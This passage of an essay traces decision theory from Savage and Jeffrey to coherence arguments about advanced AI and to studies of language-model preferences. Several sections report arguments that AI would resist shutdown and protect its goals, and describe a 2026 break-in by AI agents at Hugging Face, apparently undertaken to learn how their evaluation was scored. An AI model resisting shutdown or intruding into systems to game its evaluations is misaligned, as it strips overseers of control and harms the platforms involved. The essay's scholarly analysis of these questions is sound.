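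Savage had doubts about the completeness half of P1, because people vacillate. He considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable and guessed that this would prove "a blind alley", though he admitted that only someone who explored it with enthusiasm could find out.

An apparent counterexample to P3 is a woman going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and who prefers the suit until she learns that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage replied that the consequences are experiences, not ownership of a suit. They include a swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the friends swim. P3 therefore limits how one may describe consequences at least as much as it limits preferences.

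### From bets to probabilities

Savage proposed finding out which of two eggs a person thinks more likely to be good by asking the person to pick one and paying a dollar if it is good. He would then swap both eggs for good ones, so that only the dollar depended on the choice. In general, event A is more probable than event B for a person who would rather win a prize if A occurs than win the same prize if B occurs. This definition works only if the preference doesn't change with the size of the prize, which P4 guarantees.

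P2 makes the comparisons behave like probabilities. Suppose A is at least as probable as B, and C is incompatible with both. Bets on "A or C" and "B or C" both pay if C occurs, so by P2 that shared payment cannot affect the choice between them. "A or C" is therefore at least as probable as "B or C". Mayo-Wilson (2014) gives the full proof in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*. People who choose as Ellsberg predicted violate P2, because the shared payment does affect their choice.

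A ranking of events does not by itself determine their probabilities. If someone distinguishes only rain and no rain, and thinks rain more likely, then probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for rain fit equally well. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that, with more states, some rankings of finitely many events meet all the conditions so far but match no probabilities, a result Savage noted in his second edition.

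P6 removes both problems. Savage defended it with a coin, not necessarily fair, that the person chooses and tosses many times. If you would rather bet on C than on B, then with enough tosses you would still rather bet on C than on "B, or this exact sequence of heads and tails". From P6 he proved that the states can be divided into any number of equally probable events. With a thousand such events, if 312 together are no more probable than B but 313 are more probable, then B has a probability of at least 0.312 and less than 0.313. Ten thousand events give another decimal place, and ever finer divisions determine a single probability for B.

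### From probabilities to utilities

Savage next proved that two acts are equally good if they give the same consequences with the same probabilities, however differently they spread them over the states. He proved this for acts with finitely many possible consequences. Such an act works just like a lottery, and Savage showed that preferences among these lotteries satisfy independence and continuity. For the rest he used von Neumann and Morgenstern's own proof. If an act gives consequence x₁ on event E₁, x₂ on E₂ and so on, its value is

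P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ),

where the preferences determine P uniquely and determine u up to the choice of zero and unit.

Suppose the man's utility from breaking the egg into the bowl is 100 if the egg is good and 0 if it is rotten. The corresponding utilities are 95 and 75 for the saucer, and 78 and 80 for throwing the egg away. If he thinks the egg is rotten with probability p, the three acts have expected utilities of 100 − 100p, 95 − 20p and 78 + 2p. He should use the bowl if p is below 1/16, use the saucer if p is between 1/16 and 17/22, and throw the egg away if p is above 17/22.

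P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. In 1954 Savage thought it reasonable to suppose that utility has upper and lower limits, but he did not assume this because unlimited utilities are convenient in statistics. He and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the seven postulates already imply such limits. The prizes in a St. Petersburg game therefore cannot keep doubling in utility without end for anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven.

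### What the derivation costs

P6 rules out every finite set of states, including the two in the omelet table, so the man has to imagine the egg alongside a long series of coin tosses. In *Savage for dummies and experts*, Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) attribute this requirement to Savage's use of lotteries as an intermediate step, which needs a continuous range of probabilities. They derive expected utility directly from P1 to P5 and two weaker conditions. Under one of these, roughly, if improving an act on a whole event makes it better than another act, improving it on some part of the event makes the two equally good. Their version covers some finite cases, so P6 is probably the easiest of Savage's assumptions to give up.

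Constant acts are harder to avoid. Savage defined a preference between two consequences as a preference between two constant acts, each of which has one of those consequences in every state. One consequence in the omelet table is a five-egg omelet with a good egg lost. The matching constant act would have to waste a good egg even when the egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that the existence of such acts is a further assumption, not included among the postulates. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Savage's insistence that decisions should reveal preferences, at least in principle, without introspection, because nobody can decide between impossible acts.

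Savage's method also assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. The game theorist Robert Aumann, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), objected with the case of a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. He would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Say it is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.5 if she dies. Then a bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, a bet on her death 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a bet on a fair coin 0.375. Savage's derivation treats the prize as equally valuable in all these bets, so it concludes that the man thinks his wife has a two-thirds chance of surviving. The error can't be detected from his choices, which need not violate any postulate. They depend only on the product of probability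 and utility in each state, so doubling a state's probability and halving the utilities in it would leave them unchanged.

Savage had met the same arithmetic in 1954 while worrying about what he called small worlds. Taken literally, his theory describes one grand decision about how to live, made once with every contingency in view, and he called the idea of actually making such a decision "utterly ridiculous". People isolate small problems instead. A man named Jones chooses between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars as if these were fixed consequences, though the value of the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm. What counts as a consequence in the small world is an uncertain act in the larger one. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still give the wrong probabilities. If h and g are two of its consequences and h is the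 better, the small-world probability of an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) × (average advantage of h over g if B occurs) ÷ (average advantage overall),

where P is the person's probability in the grand world. For the husband this is 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.75, or two thirds. Savage thought the danger of being taken in remote, but he could find no usable test for it and called that "ground for caution".

The obvious repair, describing consequences more fully as "$100 and a living wife" or "$100 and a dead wife", makes the constant acts stranger, because one of them has to result in a living wife in the state in which she dies. In his reply to Aumann, Savage granted that the difficulty was serious but was willing to contemplate such acts until someone offered a better theory.

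### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey worked on his own theory from 1960 to 1964, with help near the end from the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the logician Kurt Gödel, which he acknowledged in *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey wanted to deal with states that depend on acts, without using causal notions. Suppose a student deciding whether to study draws a table with the columns "pass" and "fail". Relaxing is more pleasant than studying in both columns, so the table seems to favour relaxing, which is absurd because students who study are more likely to pass. Savage's framework can handle the case if the student redefines the states as, for example, "would pass only with study", but this puts assumptions about cause and effect into the columns. Jeffrey kept the simple columns and weighted them by their probabilities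 given each act.

He could do this because he treated acts, states and consequences alike as propositions. To act is to make a proposition true. The preference relation ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true, and *desirability* measures this. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. For incompatible propositions A and B this means

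des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a letter may contain a job offer (A), with probability 0.3 and desirability 10, or an invitation to an interview (B), with probability 0.1 and desirability 2. Learning that it contains one or the other has a desirability of (3 + 0.2)/0.4 = 8. This is closer to 10 than to 2 because the offer is three times as probable.

Such averages can give unexpected results. In *Decision*, a later chapter, Jeffrey described a person who prefers death to dishonour and does not intend to live on if dishonoured. The person assigns a probability of 0.33 and a desirability of 0 to dying dishonoured, 0.33 and 1 to dying with honour, 0.01 and −100 to living on in dishonour, and 0.33 and 10 to living with honour. Death then has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonour about −2.9. Yet the person would welcome news of staying alive, with a desirability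 of 6.8, more than news of keeping honour, at 5.5, because anyone with this resolve who is still alive has almost certainly kept honour too.

Jeffrey's formula also removes one of the difficulties with small worlds. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, observes that Savage's formula is sure to give the right value only when the table specifies everything the person cares about. Jeffrey's formula gives the same value however finely one divides the possibilities. The 8 for "offer or interview" is already an average of the values of the two outcomes, and it can replace their separate values in any further calculation.

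### Bolker's theorem

Bolker supplied the representation theorem in his Harvard dissertation of April 1965 and explained it to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The theorem assumes that a person's preferences among propositions, excluding the contradictory one, are complete and transitive and satisfy a continuity condition. The propositions must be endlessly divisible, so that every one that is not virtually impossible splits into more specific ones. The theorem also has two further axioms, which are its most distinctive.

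*Averaging* requires that if A is better than an incompatible B, then "A or B" lies between them. Bolker notes in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that this condition alone admits relations too general for decision theory. *Impartiality* supplies a test for equal probability. Suppose the letter might contain another message, D, with a desirability of 10, like the job offer. If D also has a probability of 0.3, "D or interview" is worth 8, the same as "offer or interview". If D has a probability of only 0.1, "D or interview" is worth 6. Two equally desirable propositions are therefore equally probable if joining each with a suitable third proposition by "or" gives equally desirable results. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for every suitable third proposition. Bolker proved that preferences satisfying all these conditions match some pair of probability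 and desirability functions related by Jeffrey's formula.

They usually match many such pairs. Set the desirability of a certain truth, which is no news at all, to 0. Joyce gives Bolker's equations for turning one pair of functions into another:

P′(X) = P(X)(1 + c·des(X)) and des′(X) = des(X)(1 + c)/(1 + c·des(X)).

The constant c can be any number that keeps 1 + c·des(X) safely above zero for every proposition. With c = 0.05, the letter looks like this:

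| The letter contains | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An offer | 0.30 | 10 | 0.45 | 7.0 |
| An interview | 0.10 | 2 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 0.60 | −5.3 | 0.44 | −7.6 |
| An offer or an interview | 0.40 | 8 | 0.56 | 6.0 |

Both pairs rank every proposition in the same order, but "neither" is twice as probable as an offer under P and slightly less probable than an offer under P′. The preferences therefore don't even determine which of the two the person thinks more likely. The probabilities are unique only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, which forces c to be zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the problem because the probabilities in a lottery are known in advance, whereas the weights in "A or B" are the person's own and nobody can adjust them.

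Jeffrey seems to have accepted this. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* reports that he thought it impossible to detach probabilities from utilities. Joyce argues that Savage gets uniqueness only by assuming an implausible supply of acts, and that axioms about belief itself should secure it instead. After all, a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely. That seems right, but Joyce's approach gives up on recovering a person's beliefs from preferences alone.

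### Acts as news

Jeffrey judged an act by how good the news would be that one was going to perform it, just as one can prefer sun tomorrow to rain without being able to affect the weather. In *Decision* he discussed the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If so, quitting would not improve one's health, but the 1965 theory can still favour it because continuing to smoke is bad news about one's genes.

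Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, made the difficulty famous. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A highly reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Taking only the closed box is better news, but taking both gets you a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box contains. Causal decision theorists concluded that one should judge an act by what it causes rather than by what it indicates.

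The 1965 edition of *The Logic of Decision* does not answer this. The 1983 edition adds a section on *ratifiability*, the rule that a person should choose an act that would still look best if they assumed they had finally decided on it. It also adds an appendix on preferences among preferences, and its ninth chapter sets out Bolker's axioms. Joyce agrees with the causal theorists about choice, but argues that their theory still needs Jeffrey's formula to account for rational desire.

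| | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Savage | Jeffrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person ranks | Lotteries | Acts | Propositions |
| What is given | Outcomes and their probabilities | States, consequences and every act that combines them | Propositions and their logical relations |
| What the theorem derives | Utility | Probability and utility | Probability and desirability |
| How unique it is | Utility is unique up to zero and unit | Probability is unique, and utility is unique up to zero and unit, if consequences are worth the same in every state | Neither is unique, even with zero and unit fixed, unless desirability has no upper and no lower limit |

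## From the theorems to coherence arguments about AI, 1955 to 2026

### From breaking an axiom to losing money

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker proved what follows for people who satisfy their axioms, but not that anything bad happens to people who violate them. Someone who chooses as Allais predicted has no utility function of the required kind, but need not end up poorer or regret anything. Defenders of the axioms therefore looked for ways in which violators lose by their own standards. Arguments that an agent must satisfy the axioms or risk such a loss are called *coherence arguments*.

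The oldest arguments of this kind concern belief. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a woman thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $1.20 and together pay exactly one dollar, whether or not it rains. De Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who bets in line with their degrees of belief is open to a Dutch book if those degrees break the laws of probability. His result does not constrain preferences, so a man whose degrees of belief obey those laws may still prefer Rome to Paris, Paris to London and London to Rome.

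A *money pump* exploits cyclic preferences through a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with a sure loss. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes worked through a case in 1955. A university offers Mr S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He cares more about rank than about a $500 difference in salary, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But he cares more about a $1,000 difference than about rank, so he prefers assistant to full. The head of department can offer him the assistant professorship, then charge him for each move from assistant to associate, from associate to full, and from full back to assistant. At $25 a move, Mr S. ends up $75 poorer in the job he started with.

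Independence needs a different money pump, because the preferences Allais predicted do not form a cycle among fixed options. Samuelson had defended the axiom by pointing out that only one of a lottery's prizes is ever won. If the lottery runs in stages, a person can choose again after some prizes have been ruled out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, built a game on this idea in 2008. The player prefers $24,000 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000, but prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000.

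At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and a roll above 34 ends the game without a prize. Otherwise a switch determines the prize at 12:05. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000. Before noon, A amounts to a 34% chance of $24,000 and B to a 33% chance of $27,000, so the player pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the die then shows 12, A now guarantees $24,000, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back. If the die ends the game, the player has lost the first penny. Either way, the player would have done better by leaving the switch at A.

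The economist Mark Machina had already answered arguments of this type in 1989. They assume that at 12:05 the player chooses as if the game had just begun. But someone who violates independence cares about what else might have happened, and Machina saw no reason why this should stop once the die has landed. Such a player chose B as part of a gamble that would probably pay nothing, has now run that risk, and can leave the switch at B. Machina compared this to a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, which violates independence if she is indifferent about which child gets it. When Abigail wins the toss, Benjamin demands another because his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and she replies that he has had his chance.

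Machina's reply works only for agents whose choices depend on past risks. A player without this trait might foresee the second payment and refuse to make the first. This player would keep the two pennies but would pay to have the switch locked at B, whereas a player who sticks to a plan gets B without paying for a lock. The staged game therefore works only against violators who start afresh at every stage.

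### From an ideal to a prediction

AI researchers took up expected utility as a standard for design. In the 1980s many of them turned to probability and decision theory to handle uncertainty in programs that gave expert advice, for example on medical diagnosis. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defined an ideal rational agent as one that takes whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given its evidence and knowledge.

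In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) turned this ideal into a prediction that AI systems able to improve themselves would converge on the design of a rational economic agent, whatever design they started with. In a talk that year, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he conceded that it is hard to argue that an AI which evolved in some complicated way must obey a particular set of axioms. He thought it a stronger argument that disobeying them harms the agent, so he recast the axioms as the absence of "vulnerabilities", which use up an agent's resources without any benefit by its own standards. For example, an agent with circular preferences among three cities will waste time and fuel driving from one to the next.

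Animals have such weaknesses too. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours every day for a month. Evolution removes only the weaknesses that an environment exposes, but he expected a self-improving AI to search for all its own weaknesses and remove as many as it could.

Omohundro also expected such systems to protect themselves and their goals. In a March 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he used the example of a robot built to play chess. He argued that it would resist being turned off, because it cannot win games while off. It would also protect its utility function, except in a few odd cases, because a future version with a different function would no longer try to win at chess.

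Yudkowsky developed the case for coherence in a later essay, *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities*. According to his own summary, violations of the constraints on belief and choice correspond to "qualitatively destructive or dominated behaviors". A dominated choice is one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

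1. Advanced AI will avoid sure losses.
2. Avoiding sure losses requires satisfying the axioms.
3. Whoever satisfies the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.
4. An agent that can be described in this way pursues goals and resists changes to them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the third step. The other three remain in dispute.

### An agent that cannot compare everything

Completeness is the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called it very dubious as an idealisation near the end of their book, and in 1962 Aumann went further, finding it hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. He dropped it and proved that an agent who satisfies the other axioms still has a utility function of a weaker kind. If the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher expected utility. But an option may have the higher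 expected utility without the agent preferring it, so the function no longer determines what the agent will choose.

An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). If a person is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes them prefer it. But a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. This is a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out.

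In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between either of them and B. It starts with A and may swap it for B, and then B for A-minus. Its preferences don't rule out either swap, and an agent that makes both has lost a dollar.

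Its preferences don't require the swaps either. Under a rule Thornley proposes, the agent never takes an option that is worse than one it has turned down. When it swaps A for B, it turns down A, so it then refuses to swap B for A-minus, which is worse than A. It loses nothing by its own standards in keeping B, because it does not prefer A-minus to B.

The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would force the agent to act against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A. Like Machina's mother, the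 agent avoids the loss by taking account of what has already happened.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley adds that Omohundro's derivation overlooked completeness. Omohundro showed at most that preferences should not run in a circle, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

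Several readers objected to Thornley's title because the theorems are real and do concern coherence, but that dispute is mostly about a word. A stronger objection is that an agent following his rule behaves as if its preferences were complete. In the example, it takes B over A and then refuses A-minus, which fits a utility function that ranks B first, A second and A-minus third. If the aim is to predict behaviour, the gap in the agent's preferences may not matter. For this reason, Adam Bales (2023) suspects in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the question is how to model an AI's behaviour.

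This reply holds for a single run of choices but not for everything the agent might do. The same agent, offered A-minus at the start while holding B, might accept it. A utility function that fits both runs would have to rank B at least as high as A, A above A-minus, and A-minus at least as high as B, which is impossible. So whether the agent counts as an expected utility maximiser depends on whether we consider only what it did or also what it would have done in other circumstances.

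Critics also asked for an example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Yudkowsky compared Thornley's agent to a rock, to which the theorems do not apply because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can count as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. An agent with complete preferences will often care whether someone presses its off switch, and Thornley hopes designers can use gaps in preferences to build one that doesn't.

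Bales relies on a separate problem raised by the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will accept no risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. It may then pay a penny to escape a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so it has not suffered a sure loss, even if its choices look foolish. Bales concludes that the claim that avoiding sure losses requires all four axioms is at best unsupported.

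### The robot that only twitches

Even an agent that satisfies every axiom may have no goals in the ordinary sense. Rohin Shah (2018) showed this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* by constructing a utility function that any agent maximises. The function U(h, a) equals 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets the highest possible score at every step. This holds for a robot that constantly twitches, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither pursues anything or has a reason to resist being turned off.

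The construction works because U ranks whole histories, including the agent's own actions, and not just outcomes such as money or a job. It also undermines the money pump argument. Mr S., who pays three times to end up where he began, maximises a utility function that ranks doing exactly that highest, so by that function he has lost nothing. We can accuse him of waste only because we assume that he cares about his job and his money. The coherence argument therefore shows that an agent pursues goals only if we first assume something about what the agent cares about. Shah points out that Omohundro made this assumption openly by defining an AI as a system that has goals. Richard Ngo broadly sided with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

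Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that training supplies the missing assumption. He argued that because developers grade AI systems on results, training penalises strategies that end up where they started, and would eliminate a system that valued some arbitrary history of pointless trades. He cited the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said he thought such incoherent systems could not have managed it. METR, an evaluation group that investigated the break-in, judged that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored.

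The break-in is good evidence that training can produce systems that work hard towards an outcome. But this evidence is about how people build AI, which Shah had allowed for. He agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, and argued only that intelligence and the theorems do not by themselves rule it out.

Omohundro predicted that his chess robot would resist being turned off. Chess programs do not, although they have long played better than any human and choose each move by how likely it is to lead to a win. They choose only among legal moves, and their model of the world includes the board but no off switch. To resist being turned off, an agent needs goals that this would frustrate, some understanding that it could happen, and a way to prevent it.

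### How strong is the pressure?

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that coherence does not logically require goals, but held that coherence arguments still make goal-directed AI more likely. Her example is a creature that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, with no consistent rate. If it reforms itself to avoid waste, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start wanting one peculiar sequence of trades. It will then want roughly what it wanted before and get more of it. A company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans wastes effort in the same way, even if none of them tries to obstruct the others.

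This is a claim about tendencies, and Shah's construction doesn't refute it. It is hard to tell, though, how much the tendency matters. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists what has to be true before a system reforms itself. The system must be able to detect the conflict among its preferences and to change them. The likely loss must be large enough to be worth the trouble, and the system must regard it as a loss. According to the page, the pressure to reform may often be too weak to matter, as far as anyone knows.

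Bales gives reasons to think it is limited. A weakness does no harm unless someone finds it and has the means to exploit it, and a swindler who fails with a money pump can still use lies or threats. Removing every weakness also takes work that could instead make the system better at something else. Checking all of one's preferences against each other becomes computationally intractable when the possibilities are described in fine detail.

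Even an AI with circular preferences has a reason to preserve them in a successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C instead of C to A. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

Bales also observes that many companies survive in competitive markets even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. This is weaker evidence, since a board has to settle disagreements between people and a single AI system may not. He concludes only that he expects AI to come closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in situations that it meets often or in which others are likely to exploit it. Predicting what such a system will do also requires knowing something about its utility function, which the axioms do not provide.

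Some researchers, including Abram Demski in a 2020 essay, prefer Jeffrey's framework for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Jeffrey treats the agent's acts as propositions about that world, so the agent can have beliefs about them as it does about anything else. The framework also doesn't need Savage's complete descriptions of the world or impossible constant acts.

### Do language models satisfy the axioms?

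Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested some of this on language models in *Utility Engineering*, published in February 2025. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer, requiring them to pick one. They presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour an option based on its position.

The researchers then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

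Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time, and the larger the gap between them, the more reliably it picks the better one.

More capable models fitted this pattern better. To test transitivity, the researchers drew sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model's choices would form a cycle, which was below 1% for the largest models. They also asked about lotteries, and found that the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes in more capable models. When a question did not force a choice between two labelled options, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

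These results are evidence against the idea that language models choose at random or merely react to the order of the options. They are weaker evidence for completeness, because a forced choice cannot reveal a preferential gap. A model that picks the egg and the album equally often may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them, and the fitted function assigns them equal utility in either case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to improve one option noticeably and see whether the even split persists.

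Answers to questionnaires also depend on how the questions are presented. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a study of the cultural values that language models express, that the answers shifted with the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues reduced one such effect by averaging over both orders of the two options, but averaging can also hide it. A model that always picks the first option would choose each option half the time and count as indifferent. In a real sequence of trades, it would see each offer in only one order, and someone who knew this about the model could choose that order.
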